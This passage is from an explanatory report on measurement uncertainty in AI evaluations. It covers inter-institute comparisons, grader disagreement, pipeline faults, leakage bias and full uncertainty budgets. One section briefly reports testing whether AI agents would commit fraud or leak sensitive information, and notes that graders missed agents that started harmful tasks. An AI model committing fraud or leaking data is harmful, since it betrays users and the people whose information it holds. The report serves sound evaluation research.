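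The rules also limit how institutes can revise their results. If one result looks odd, the pilot asks that institute to check for numerical errors, but doesn't say how far off the result is or in which direction. If the institute finds no error, the result stands.

### Proficiency tests

Ordinary laboratories take proficiency tests instead, and accreditation bodies require them to do so regularly. The standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organisers, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. The organiser sends every laboratory the same kind of sample without revealing its value, and scores each result with

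z = (x − X) ÷ σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a magnitude between 2 and 3 is a warning, and anything larger calls for action. If a water sample contains 18.3 micrograms of lead per kilogram and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 19.6 gets a z of 2.6.

The z-score ignores the uncertainty that the laboratory claimed. To check that as well, metrologists use

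E = (x₁ − x₂) ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

where each U is an expanded uncertainty. A magnitude above 1 signals that two results disagree by more than their uncertainties can explain. If the laboratory reported 19.6 ± 0.5 and the reference value is 18.3 ± 0.1, E is about 2.5. If it had reported 19.6 ± 2, E would be only 0.65 and it would pass, although few customers want a lead measurement that vague. An organiser who calculates both scores can catch laboratories that are inaccurate and laboratories that hide behind wide intervals.

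Calculating E requires a stated uncertainty. In a 2006 comparison of noise in electronic oscillators, one laboratory's result was far from the others, and the laboratory later found a technical fault. Three other laboratories reported values close to the average but no uncertainty, so nobody could tell whether they knew how good their measurements were.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, government AI institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which they belong, published the scores on two old benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. Its F1 score gives partial credit for a response that shares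 words with the recorded answer.

| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompt on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower than the US score. The teams shared their code, read transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on response length and to the parser, the part of the software that extracts the final answer from a response. Llama had presumably solved many of the problems on which it lost points, but the software had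 cut off or misread its answers.

The network does not define its ± figures. For a model that solves 96.4% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is √(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 1,319), or 0.5 points, and the same calculation for the UK gives 0.6. The figures are therefore almost certainly standard uncertainties, and U is twice as large. For the UK and US results, this gives:

GSM8K: E = (96.4 − 94.8) ÷ √(1.0² + 1.2²) = 1.0

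SQuAD2.0: E = (82.7 − 73.3) ÷ √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 9.4

A reader who read the ± figures as expanded uncertainties would get an E of 2.0 on GSM8K and conclude that the two institutes clearly disagreed. Singapore gave no uncertainty. If we estimate it with the same standard-error formula, Singapore's E against the US falls from 3.4 before the correction to 0.1 after it.

The UK and US institutes probably agreed less well on GSM8K than an E of 1.0 indicates. E is calculated as if their errors were independent, but both institutes used the same 1,319 problems. If many of those problems happen to be easy, both scores rise and the difference between them stays the same. Only the problems that one run got right and the other got wrong add uncertainty to the difference.

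The scores imply that the US run solved 21 more problems. If it solved 31 that the UK run missed, and missed 10 that the UK run solved, the standard uncertainty of the difference would be about √(31 + 10) ÷ 1,319, or 0.49 points instead of 0.78, and E would rise to 1.6. If the UK run missed everything that the US run missed plus 21 more, E would be 2.3. E would stay near 1.0 only if the two runs failed on almost entirely different problems, which is unlikely because some problems are hard however the evaluator words the prompt. Laboratories that use the same items should therefore exchange and compare item-by-item results.

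Joint debugging was a sensible way to learn about methods, the pilot's aim. But it would break the rules of a key comparison, and it makes the final agreement weaker evidence. A team whose score is out of line looks harder for mistakes than a team whose score fits, so a mistake that all three institutes shared could easily have survived. Singapore's 96.2 shows that the teams found a fault, but it does not independently confirm the American 96.4.

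The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the US team spent extra time improving its own, so the much larger E on SQuAD2.0 doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. As with the acid-washed soil, each score depends on the procedure that defines it. The scores from basic instructions are more useful to a company whose staff will type plain questions, while the US score is more useful to someone who wants to know what a skilled user could get out of the model.

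The participants suggested reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies and registering the method before a test begins. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has also written guidance on comparability, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

### Comparing human markers

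The network's next exercise, in February 2025, tested how two open models handle harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin. Staff at each institute marked responses in the languages they knew and compared their marks with those of an AI grader.

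The travelling artefact was a set of prompts, which could change in transit. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone get round the copyright on a T. S. Eliot poem. The Cantonese responses went to markers in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful. In a key comparison, the pilot laboratory would detect such a change because it repeatedly re-measures the artefact. For translated prompts, a bilingual expert could judge both versions before anyone gives them to a model.

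The markers also had different standards. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the English marker considered the answer too vague to help anyone, while the French marker considered it harmful. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, but a sizeable minority still came from differences between the markers.

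The AI grader and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four other languages. The markers found 81 of 400 Japanese responses from one model unacceptable. The grader rejected 41 of these and passed the other 40, and it never rejected a response that the markers accepted. The markers could see the grader's verdicts, which may have discouraged them from overruling a rejection. Japan's institute recommended blind marking for this reason, and the network kept the grader's verdicts off the main marking sheet in its next exercise.

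The International Network's third joint testing exercise tested AI agents. The network published the results at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. One part tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests, and human markers and two AI graders judged each agent's actions.

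In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one automated grader disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%. The graders were usually too lenient, for instance when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, though, both were stricter than the human markers. This could be because the graders behave differently in Mandarin or because the Mandarin markers were lenient. The results can't show which, since each institute mainly marked its own languages, although Australia, Japan and Korea did check Singapore's marks on the English responses. Next time, every marker could also mark the same hundred English responses, which would show which markers are strict or lenient.

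Each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. At a pass rate of 46%, the expanded uncertainty is about 8 points, so a five-point gap between two languages could easily be chance. The gap between 15% and 36% is too large to be chance alone, although some of it comes from picking the lowest and highest of nine languages.

### The cybersecurity tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the other part of the exercise. They gave two open models a total of 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each. On about half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for one model and 57% for the other), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a puzzle.

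The three bodies first ran a common baseline to make their set-ups consistent, then each changed different settings, such as the temperature or the tools available to the agent. This covered more settings than three identical tests would have, but it was a poor way to compare laboratories. Seah and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model with terms for the benchmark, the AI model and the settings, but none for the laboratory. A fault on one laboratory's computers could therefore look like an effect of the settings that laboratory had changed.

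Signs of a broken test environment, such as a missing file or a failed internet connection, appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle referred the agent to a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of this. A fourth laboratory that downloaded the same puzzle would have reproduced the mistake, so its results would have agreed with the others.

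The write-up also contains a small error. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F barely changed. The list of main findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeats the error in its summary. An evaluator who followed the summary would adjust the wrong model.

### Comparisons nobody planned

Organisations also publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark without having agreed to compare them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 22,235 models in 31 different formats. In one old example, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8% with another. The first program checked which letter, A to D, the model chose. The second compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each option, which is a different task even though the questions are the same.

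Sometimes results differ only in their units. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One program gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.47 and another gave it 8.8 on the same text. Both found the same total error, but one divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. The text had about 1.28 tokens per word, and 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8. Anyone who knows both definitions can convert between them, but papers often report "perplexity" without the definition.

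Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, and compared each item with the official record. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the item scores matched, and the mismatches were consistent with the normal randomness of model output. Results on a test of matching product listings could not be compared, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows and the same recipe had therefore selected different items. On a reasoning test, the official responses from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero. The rerun produced real responses with low scores, so a laboratory using the official record as its reference would have judged a proper run to be faulty.

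*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in its database. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than 5%. Across all pairs with several reporters, the share was 7.2%. The two figures have different denominators, and organisations don't choose at random which models to retest, so neither is a good estimate of how often a second laboratory would disagree.

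The 5% threshold also does not account for the size of the test. On a 50-item test, a gap of six points is only three items and may be due to chance. On SQuAD2.0, which has nearly 12,000 questions, a gap of two points would be real but would fall below the threshold. E handles both cases correctly, provided both parties state an uncertainty.

It is usually harder to find out why two laboratories' results disagree than to notice that they do. Reuel and colleagues report that 96.5% of results lack at least one setting that another laboratory would need to repeat the test, most often the temperature or the maximum length of a response. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers reported none.

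### How much the test software can matter

Errors can be much larger than the pilot's 6.5 points on GSM8K. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark's software ended each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts with reasoning that contains a line break, so the software recorded blank answers. Letting the model finish and ignoring the reasoning when reading the answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

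Changing how answers are extracted from responses moved one model's score by 79.7 points. Effects this large are rare, and the median among the affected models was 1.3 points. A laboratory could therefore use faulty software for years, get sensible scores for most models, and then badly misjudge a new model that formats its answers differently.

Berriche and colleagues also wrote a program that used the same settings on all eight benchmarks wherever the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Two laboratories therefore have to agree on the software before they can learn much from comparing ranks. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that several of the settings had other defensible values, so the new rankings aren't necessarily right.

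### What agreement shows

Agreement between laboratories that use the same items and answer key shows that the instructions are complete enough for outsiders to follow and that no laboratory's software has failed in an unusual way. It does not show that the key is right. If ten careful laboratories gave model B the earlier test with 60 wrong answers in its key, all ten would report about 80.5%, four points too low, and E would be close to zero for every pair of laboratories.

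Shared software causes the same problem and can make a correct laboratory look wrong. Organisers of proficiency tests often use the participants' average as the assigned value. Suppose eight of ten laboratories use a popular program that cuts off long responses and get 90%, while two use a program that doesn't and get 96%. An average that resists outliers would be about 90%. With σ set at 2 points, the two correct laboratories would each get a z of 3 and have to explain their results.

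Metrologists reduce this risk by comparing methods that work differently, as they do for the kilogram. For an AI test, two laboratories could work from the same written definition of what the test is meant to measure, but each write its own items and use separate experts and graders.

The two laboratories' scores would differ because one set of items would be harder, but if they tested several models, they could compare the gaps between models. Suppose one laboratory gives two models 70% and 62%, and the other gives them 64% and 57%. Each model's scores differ by five or six points, but the gaps between the models are eight and seven points, so both laboratories find much the same difference. This agreement would be far better evidence than ten identical runs of one test. Using two sets of items would also cost much more, and the laboratories could not interpret a disagreement unless they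 had first shown that they could run the same test in the same way.

### A blind round with planted faults

A proficiency test could check that first step cheaply. Chemists make test samples by adding a known amount of lead to clean water. Similarly, the test's organiser could build a dummy model that evaluators access online like any other model but that returns prepared responses. The organiser would then know the exact correct score without relying on the average of participants' results.

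Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the dummy answers 800 of them correctly. The organiser hides five kinds of fault among the questions and responses, most of them copied from real failures.

| Planted fault | Questions | Score if a laboratory misses only this fault |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer comes after very long reasoning | 80 | 72.0% |
| The correct answer comes after a line break | 40 | 76.0% |
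| The correct number has an unusual form, such as 1,250.00 for 1250 | 20 | 78.0% |
| The response is correct but the answer key is wrong | 10 | 79.0% |
| The response gives the correct answer, then changes to a wrong one | 5 | 80.5% |

Each row has twice as many questions as the next, so every combination of faults produces a different score. A laboratory that reported 74.5% would have lost the answers after line breaks and the unusual numbers, and given credit for the answers that the dummy changed. The score identifies the faults only if a laboratory misses all or none of the questions in each row, so the organiser should also collect item-by-item results.

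With σ set at one percentage point, the five scores in the table have z-scores of −8, −4, −2, −1 and 0.5. A laboratory that never noticed the ten wrong keys would pass, so the organiser should also ask for a list of suspect questions. E would test the laboratories' claims about uncertainty. A laboratory that lost the long answers and calculated only sampling error would report 72.0% ± 2.8. The true value is exactly 80%, so the magnitude of E would be 2.8, which shows that the laboratory left out its largest error.

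Laboratories that use AI graders would also receive a set of control responses. Some of these should open with a warning and then give the harmful information anyway, since such responses were the most common reason the grader and people disagreed in the language exercise.

People take more care when they know they are being tested, so laboratories could agree in advance to a blind round at some point in the year, in which the organiser places its order as an ordinary customer. The organiser could also give each laboratory a version with a different correct total, such as 800, 785 or 810, so that a score copied from another laboratory would be wrong.

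A dummy returns the same response however the evaluator words the prompt, so this round would not test skill at writing prompts, which separated the institutes on SQuAD2.0. To test that skill, the organiser would need to give every laboratory a real open model with the same weights and a fixed amount of time to improve the prompt. No one would know the model's true score in advance, so the laboratories would have to compare their results with each other, as the national institutes do.

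## Uncertainty budgets for AI test scores

The uncertainties that the UK and US institutes gave for their Llama scores almost certainly covered only the error from having a limited number of test items. The answer key, the grader and the choice of prompt can change a score just as much, and a full uncertainty budget has a line for each.

### How to build a budget

Metrologists have used much the same procedure since 1993. It comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which they usually call the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, and it has seven main steps:

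1. Define the measurand in enough detail for the accuracy required. A laboratory that measures a steel bar to the nearest micrometre has to specify the temperature, because steel expands. If it measures to the nearest millimetre, it can leave the temperature out.
2. Write the measurement model, an equation that links the result to everything that affects it. For an AI test, this could be: true accuracy = raw score + correction for the grader + correction for the answer key − gain from leakage.
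3. List the inputs, including those whose best estimate is zero, such as a correction for the choice of prompt.
4. Estimate the standard uncertainty of each input, either from the spread of repeated measurements (Type A) or by other means, such as a certificate or expert judgement (Type B).
5. Correct the result for every known bias, and include the uncertainty of each correction.
6. Combine the uncertainties.
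7. Multiply the total by a coverage factor, usually 2, and report the result with the full list of inputs.

An evaluator who relies on judgement needs a rule for turning an opinion into a standard deviation. If a technician knows only that a temperature is between 96 and 104 °C, the evaluator usually treats every value in that range as equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then half the width of the range divided by √3, or 2.3 °C. Judgement isn't necessarily worse than statistics, since a standard uncertainty calculated from ten repeats is itself uncertain by about 24%.

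The formula for the sixth step is:

u² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + (c₃u₃)² + …

Each u on the right is the standard uncertainty of one input, and each c is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. For example, under the key-error formula above, one more percentage point of wrong keys lowers the score of a model that is right 80% of the time by about 0.8 points, so the size of c is about 0.8.

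This works only if the errors in the inputs are unrelated. If two of them are correlated, the evaluator has to add 2c₁c₂u₁u₂r for that pair, where r is their correlation coefficient. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory calibrates against a single standard and connects in series. The standard has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and any error in it affects all ten resistors in the same way, so the total resistance has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. The formula without the extra terms gives only 0.32 ohms.

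Suppose an AI grader marks ten subtests and contributes 1.5 points of uncertainty to each. If its errors are unrelated from one subtest to the next, they partly cancel, and the average score is uncertain by about 0.5 points. If the grader is equally lenient on all ten, the errors don't cancel, and the average is uncertain by the full 1.5 points.

The formula also treats the measurement model as a straight line near the estimate, which is a poor approximation for scores close to 100%. A result of 98% ± 4 points, for example, includes impossible scores above 100%. The National Physical Laboratory's *Data science for the SI* mentions a companion guide for such cases, which uses the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws random values for the inputs many times and records the spread of the results.

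An uncertainty budget does not cover mistakes such as software recording blank answers, as one cybersecurity benchmark's software did for Qwen3.6. Someone has to find and fix the fault.

### The items in the test and all similar items

A score of 80% can describe a model's accuracy on the fixed items in a benchmark or estimate its accuracy on all the items that could have been in it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, because customers will not ask the exact questions in the test.

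The two have different uncertainties. Suppose a model gets 80% on a 500-item test. The variance of a single answer, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, is 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16. Suppose 0.11 of this comes from some items being harder than others, and 0.05 from the model answering the same item differently on different attempts. The table gives the standard uncertainty in percentage points.

| Attempts at each item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
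|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Repeating the test eventually removes all the uncertainty about these 500 items, but it cannot show how the model would do on other items. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, gives the 1.8 in the first row. That figure is a valid uncertainty for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark while the evidence that one is better in general remains weak.

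Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method long used in other fields. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty, then uses them to calculate the chance of a right answer. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, so the results apply beyond the items in the test. They applied the method to 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test based on MMLU). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were often narrower.

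The method also revealed patterns in the tests that averages would have hidden. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were poor predictors of which questions the models got wrong. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the writers misjudged the difficulty.

The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent across attempts at the same question on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favour new questions for the table task and repeated attempts for the logic task.

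The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how item difficulties are distributed, though evaluators can check some of these against the data. "All similar items" is also hard to define, because test builders rarely draw items at random from a defined pool. For Humanity's Last Exam, the similar items would be other questions hard enough to pass its makers' filter, and few users ask such questions.

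More importantly, these intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of items and the randomness of the answers. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks names the same two sources of uncertainty and warns that the analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends measuring these effects by rewording prompts, changing data formats and simulating faults. An evaluator could include the results in an uncertainty budget.

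### Tests with very few items

Some tests of AI agents cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results for each kind of task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute for such tests. Like NIST's method, it uses linear models with several levels, in which attempts belong to items, items to subjects, and subjects to broader domains. It differs mainly in being Bayesian, meaning the evaluator states beforehand which values are plausible and then updates that judgment with the data.

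The levels let results in one subject inform the estimate for another, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent solves three of four computer forensics tasks but only 40% of hacking tasks in general. If the general rate counts as much as ten forensics tasks, the estimate for forensics is (3 + 4) ÷ (4 + 10), or 50%, instead of 75%. In practice, the method calculates the weight from how much the subjects differ.

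A Bayesian analysis is particularly useful when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that becomes concerned about a model once it answers 25% of a test correctly, and ask whether 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% risky. Suppose the test has 20 tasks and the evaluator initially treats every success rate as equally likely. If the model solves six tasks, there is a 74% chance that its true success rate is above 25%. If it solves four, its score of 20% is below the threshold, but the chance is still 37%. A developer could decide in advance how large a chance it will tolerate.

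With so little data, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, so the evaluator should report how it changes under different ones. Partial pooling also pulls unusual results towards the average. This usually improves accuracy, but in a safety test the unusual result may reflect the one dangerous skill the evaluator was looking for. The report should therefore give the raw score of three out of four next to the pooled estimate of 50%.

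### A full budget for one score

Suppose a model scores 80% on one run of a 500-item test, after small corrections for known errors in the grader and the answer key. The evaluator wants to know the model's accuracy on similar items with any reasonable set-up. All the numbers in this budget are invented.

| Source of uncertainty | Basis for the estimate | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
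| Choice of items | √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) | 1.8 |
| Differences between repeated runs | Ten runs of a cheaper model | 0.8 |
| AI grader | People's checks of 200 responses | 1.5 |
| Answer key | Experts' judgement | 1.0 |
| Possible leakage | Search for copies, then judgement | 1.5 |
| Choice of set-up | Trials of several prompts and tools on a cheaper model | 2.0 |
| **Combined** | Square root of the sum of squares | **3.7** |
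| **Expanded** | Coverage factor of 2 | **7.3** |

The line for repeated runs is 0.8 points, although the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.3. Randomness in single answers would alone produce a standard deviation of 1.0, and the 1.8 in the first line already includes this randomness, so entering the full 1.3 would count it twice. The remainder, √(1.3² − 1.0²) or 0.8, comes from whatever affects a whole run at once, such as a busy server that cuts responses short.

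People checked a random 200 of the grader's 500 verdicts and disagreed with 15, almost equally in both directions. The correction is therefore close to zero, but its standard uncertainty is √(0.075 ÷ 200 × 300 ÷ 500), or 1.5 points. The last fraction accounts for the 300 unchecked verdicts. For the key, the experts believed that the corrected score could still be up to 1.7 points too high or too low. Dividing by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 1.0 point.

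The leakage estimate is based on a search that found copies of 103 test items in public training data. Leakage could have added anywhere from 0 points, if the model recalled none of those answers, to 5.2 points, if it recalled all of them and so got about 26 more items right than it otherwise would have. Treating every value in that range as equally likely, the standard uncertainty is half the range divided by √3, which is 2.6 ÷ √3, or 1.5 points.

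An ordinary error bar, which reflects only the choice of items, would show an expanded uncertainty of 3.6 points, about half the full 7.3. Using 2,000 items instead of 500 would reduce the full uncertainty only to 6.6 points. Specifying the exact prompt and tools in the definition of the measurand would instead reduce it to 6.1 at no extra expense, but the score would then apply only to that set-up.

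The total is also calculated as if the six errors were uncorrelated. If the model that grades the responses also helped to write the answer key, errors in the grading and the key may be correlated. If that correlation were 1, the expanded uncertainty would be 8.1 points.

### A three-point lead

Suppose a second model takes the same test and scores 77%. If none of the errors cancelled, the difference between the scores would have a standard uncertainty of about 5.2 points and an expanded uncertainty of 10.3 points. But some errors affect both models alike, so they cancel in the difference.

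| Source of uncertainty | One score (points) | Difference between two scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Differences between repeated runs | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| AI grader | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Answer key | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Possible leakage | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Choice of set-up | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| **Combined** | **3.7** | **3.8** |
| **Expanded** | **7.3** | **7.6** |

Errors in the answer key nearly cancel in a comparison of two models, because both models lose marks on the same faulty items. They would not cancel if one of the models had helped to write the key. These errors also affect some other measures more than they affect accuracy. The Princeton researchers tested how well AI agents could predict their own failures on a customer service benchmark. An agent that was confident and right looked overconfident whenever the key was wrong, and nearly every agent's results improved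 when the researchers used only tasks with verified answers.

When two models are compared on the same items, the uncertainty from the choice of items partly cancels. In the comparison of the GSM8K runs, the first model alone solves 42 items and the second alone solves 27, so 69 items contribute to the uncertainty of the difference. The uncertainty from the choice of set-up also partly cancels, since a clearer prompt usually helps both models, though seldom by the same amount.

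The other three lines do not cancel, so each grows by a factor of √2. Each model has its own runs and its own sample of responses for people to check. A grader's leniency would cancel if it were equal for both models, but graders' error rates can differ greatly between models, as they did for Gemma and Qwen. Leakage depends on each developer's training data.

The true difference could therefore be from 4.6 points in the second model's favour to 10.6 points in the first's. A three-point lead would be hard to establish even on a much better test. With 2,000 items, grading by computer program and no leakage, the expanded uncertainty would still be 3.7 points, mostly because of the set-up and differences between runs.

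### Leakage as a one-sided bias

Leakage only raises scores, in this example by 0 to 5.2 points, with an average of 2.6. Including leakage as a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points treats it as equally likely to have raised or lowered the score, so the symmetric interval of 72.7% to 87.3% is too high at both ends. An evaluator can instead correct the score, state a bound or decline to report a score.

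JCGM recommends correcting any known bias. Subtracting the average gain gives 77.4% ± 7.3 points, or 70.1% to 84.7%. The 1.5 points stay in the budget but now represent the uncertainty of the correction.

A laboratory that knows about a bias but cannot easily correct each reading can make the interval lopsided instead. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, worked out how to do this for factories. If δ is the bias and U is the expanded uncertainty the result would have after correction, then:

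upper margin = U − δ

lower margin = U + δ

If either margin comes out negative, the laboratory replaces it with zero. In one of their examples, a machine measures lengths 4.0 micrometres too short, and U is 10.6 micrometres. The true length is then between 6.6 micrometres below the reading and 14.6 above it. For the AI score, a bias of 2.6 points gives margins of 4.7 points above and 9.9 below 80%, which is the same interval as for the corrected score.

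Phillips and colleagues warn against treating the bias as one more term to square and add. When the bias is twice the combined standard uncertainty, adding its square before multiplying by the coverage factor makes the interval wider than necessary, so it contains the true value almost every time. Adding the square afterwards gives an interval that contains the true value less than 80% of the time, although readers will assume 95%.

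The difficulty with leakage is finding δ. An evaluator can write fresh items of equal difficulty and measure how far the score falls. Subtracting that fall from the old score gives the score on the fresh items, so the evaluator might as well report that score and retire the old test. The 2.6 points in the example depend instead on a guess that every gain between 0 and 5.2 points was equally likely. NIST's statistics handbook notes that a correction is hard to justify when nobody fully understands the cause of a bias, and recommends reporting the measurement as taken, with an adjusted uncertainty.

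Bounding requires less guesswork. If a share L of the items leaked, the model recalled every one of those answers, and its score was s, then its accuracy on the rest was:

a = (s − L) ÷ (1 − L)

With 103 of 500 items leaked and a score of 80%, this gives 74.8%. The evaluator removes leakage from the budget, which reduces the expanded uncertainty to 6.7 points, and subtracts the possible 5.2-point difference from the lower end only. The reported score is then 80%, with an interval from 68.1% to 86.7%. This interval is wider than the corrected one, but a reader can see what it assumes.

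The bound covers only the copies the search found. It could also fail if leaked items help a model answer the others, as they did with the MuSR puzzles. An evaluator who suspects that the search missed copies or that leaked items helped in this way should widen the bound or use a different test.

An evaluator can reasonably decline to report a score when the bound is too wide for the decision at hand. If only the first model could have trained on the leaked items, its three-point lead could really be a 2.2-point deficit, even before counting the other uncertainties. In that case, the evaluator should refuse to rank the two models. For a test like MBPP, where a search found copies of every item, L is 1 and the formula gives no lower limit. The evaluator should still publish the refusal and the reason for it. Otherwise, a developer could avoid an unwelcome score by letting the test leak into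 its training data.

### When a test does not measure what its name suggests

JCGM uses "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that results from the limited detail in the measurand's definition. No laboratory can reduce the total uncertainty below this amount without changing the definition. In the budget above, the 2.0 points for the choice of set-up are definitional uncertainty. Even with unlimited items and a perfect grader and key, the expanded uncertainty would be at least 4 points until the evaluator specified the prompt.

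Names such as "reasoning" and "bias" leave much more than the prompt undefined. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined how much this matters by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should be more like each other than like those from tests of something else. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely beat the middling ones and four because of problems with answer formats.

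Capability tests tended to rank the models similarly, but tests of the same concept often agreed no more than tests of different concepts. For example, rankings from two knowledge tests were about as similar as rankings from a knowledge test and a reasoning test. Safety tests often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same concept, and some pairs of refusal tests or bias tests ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

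How a test was scored could affect its ranking of models more than the concept it was meant to measure. Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared type of scoring each contributed to similar rankings among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they divided the tests into those with an AI grader and those without, the coefficient was 0.53 for shared scoring and −0.06 for a shared concept, so knowing that two tests shared a concept did not help predict whether they would rank models alike. When they used three types of scoring, a shared concept did help, but only half as much as shared scoring (0.14 against 0.28).

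This does not prove that the graders' errors caused the similarity. The tests with AI graders also asked for free-form responses, and a model that writes well may do well on all of them. Separating the two explanations would require having people and several AI graders score the same responses, then checking whether the rankings still resembled each other. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which probably explains much of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge.

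BBQ is a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

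Some tests did measure something distinct. Over-refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmless requests. Models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these tests, as the designers intended.

A test can be good even if its items agree only weakly with each other. Doctors add up scores for five signs, including heart rate and skin colour, to get a newborn's Apgar score, and the total can be useful even if the signs do not rise and fall together. "Safety" may similarly combine several unrelated behaviours.

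### Whether such doubt belongs in the number

Metrologists disagree about what uncertainty is. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain that the 1993 guide defined it as a number describing the spread of values one could reasonably give the measurand. A 2023 introduction to the guide called it the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. Mari and colleagues oppose the change, partly because most everyday measurands are too loosely defined to have a single true value. They also question whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts.

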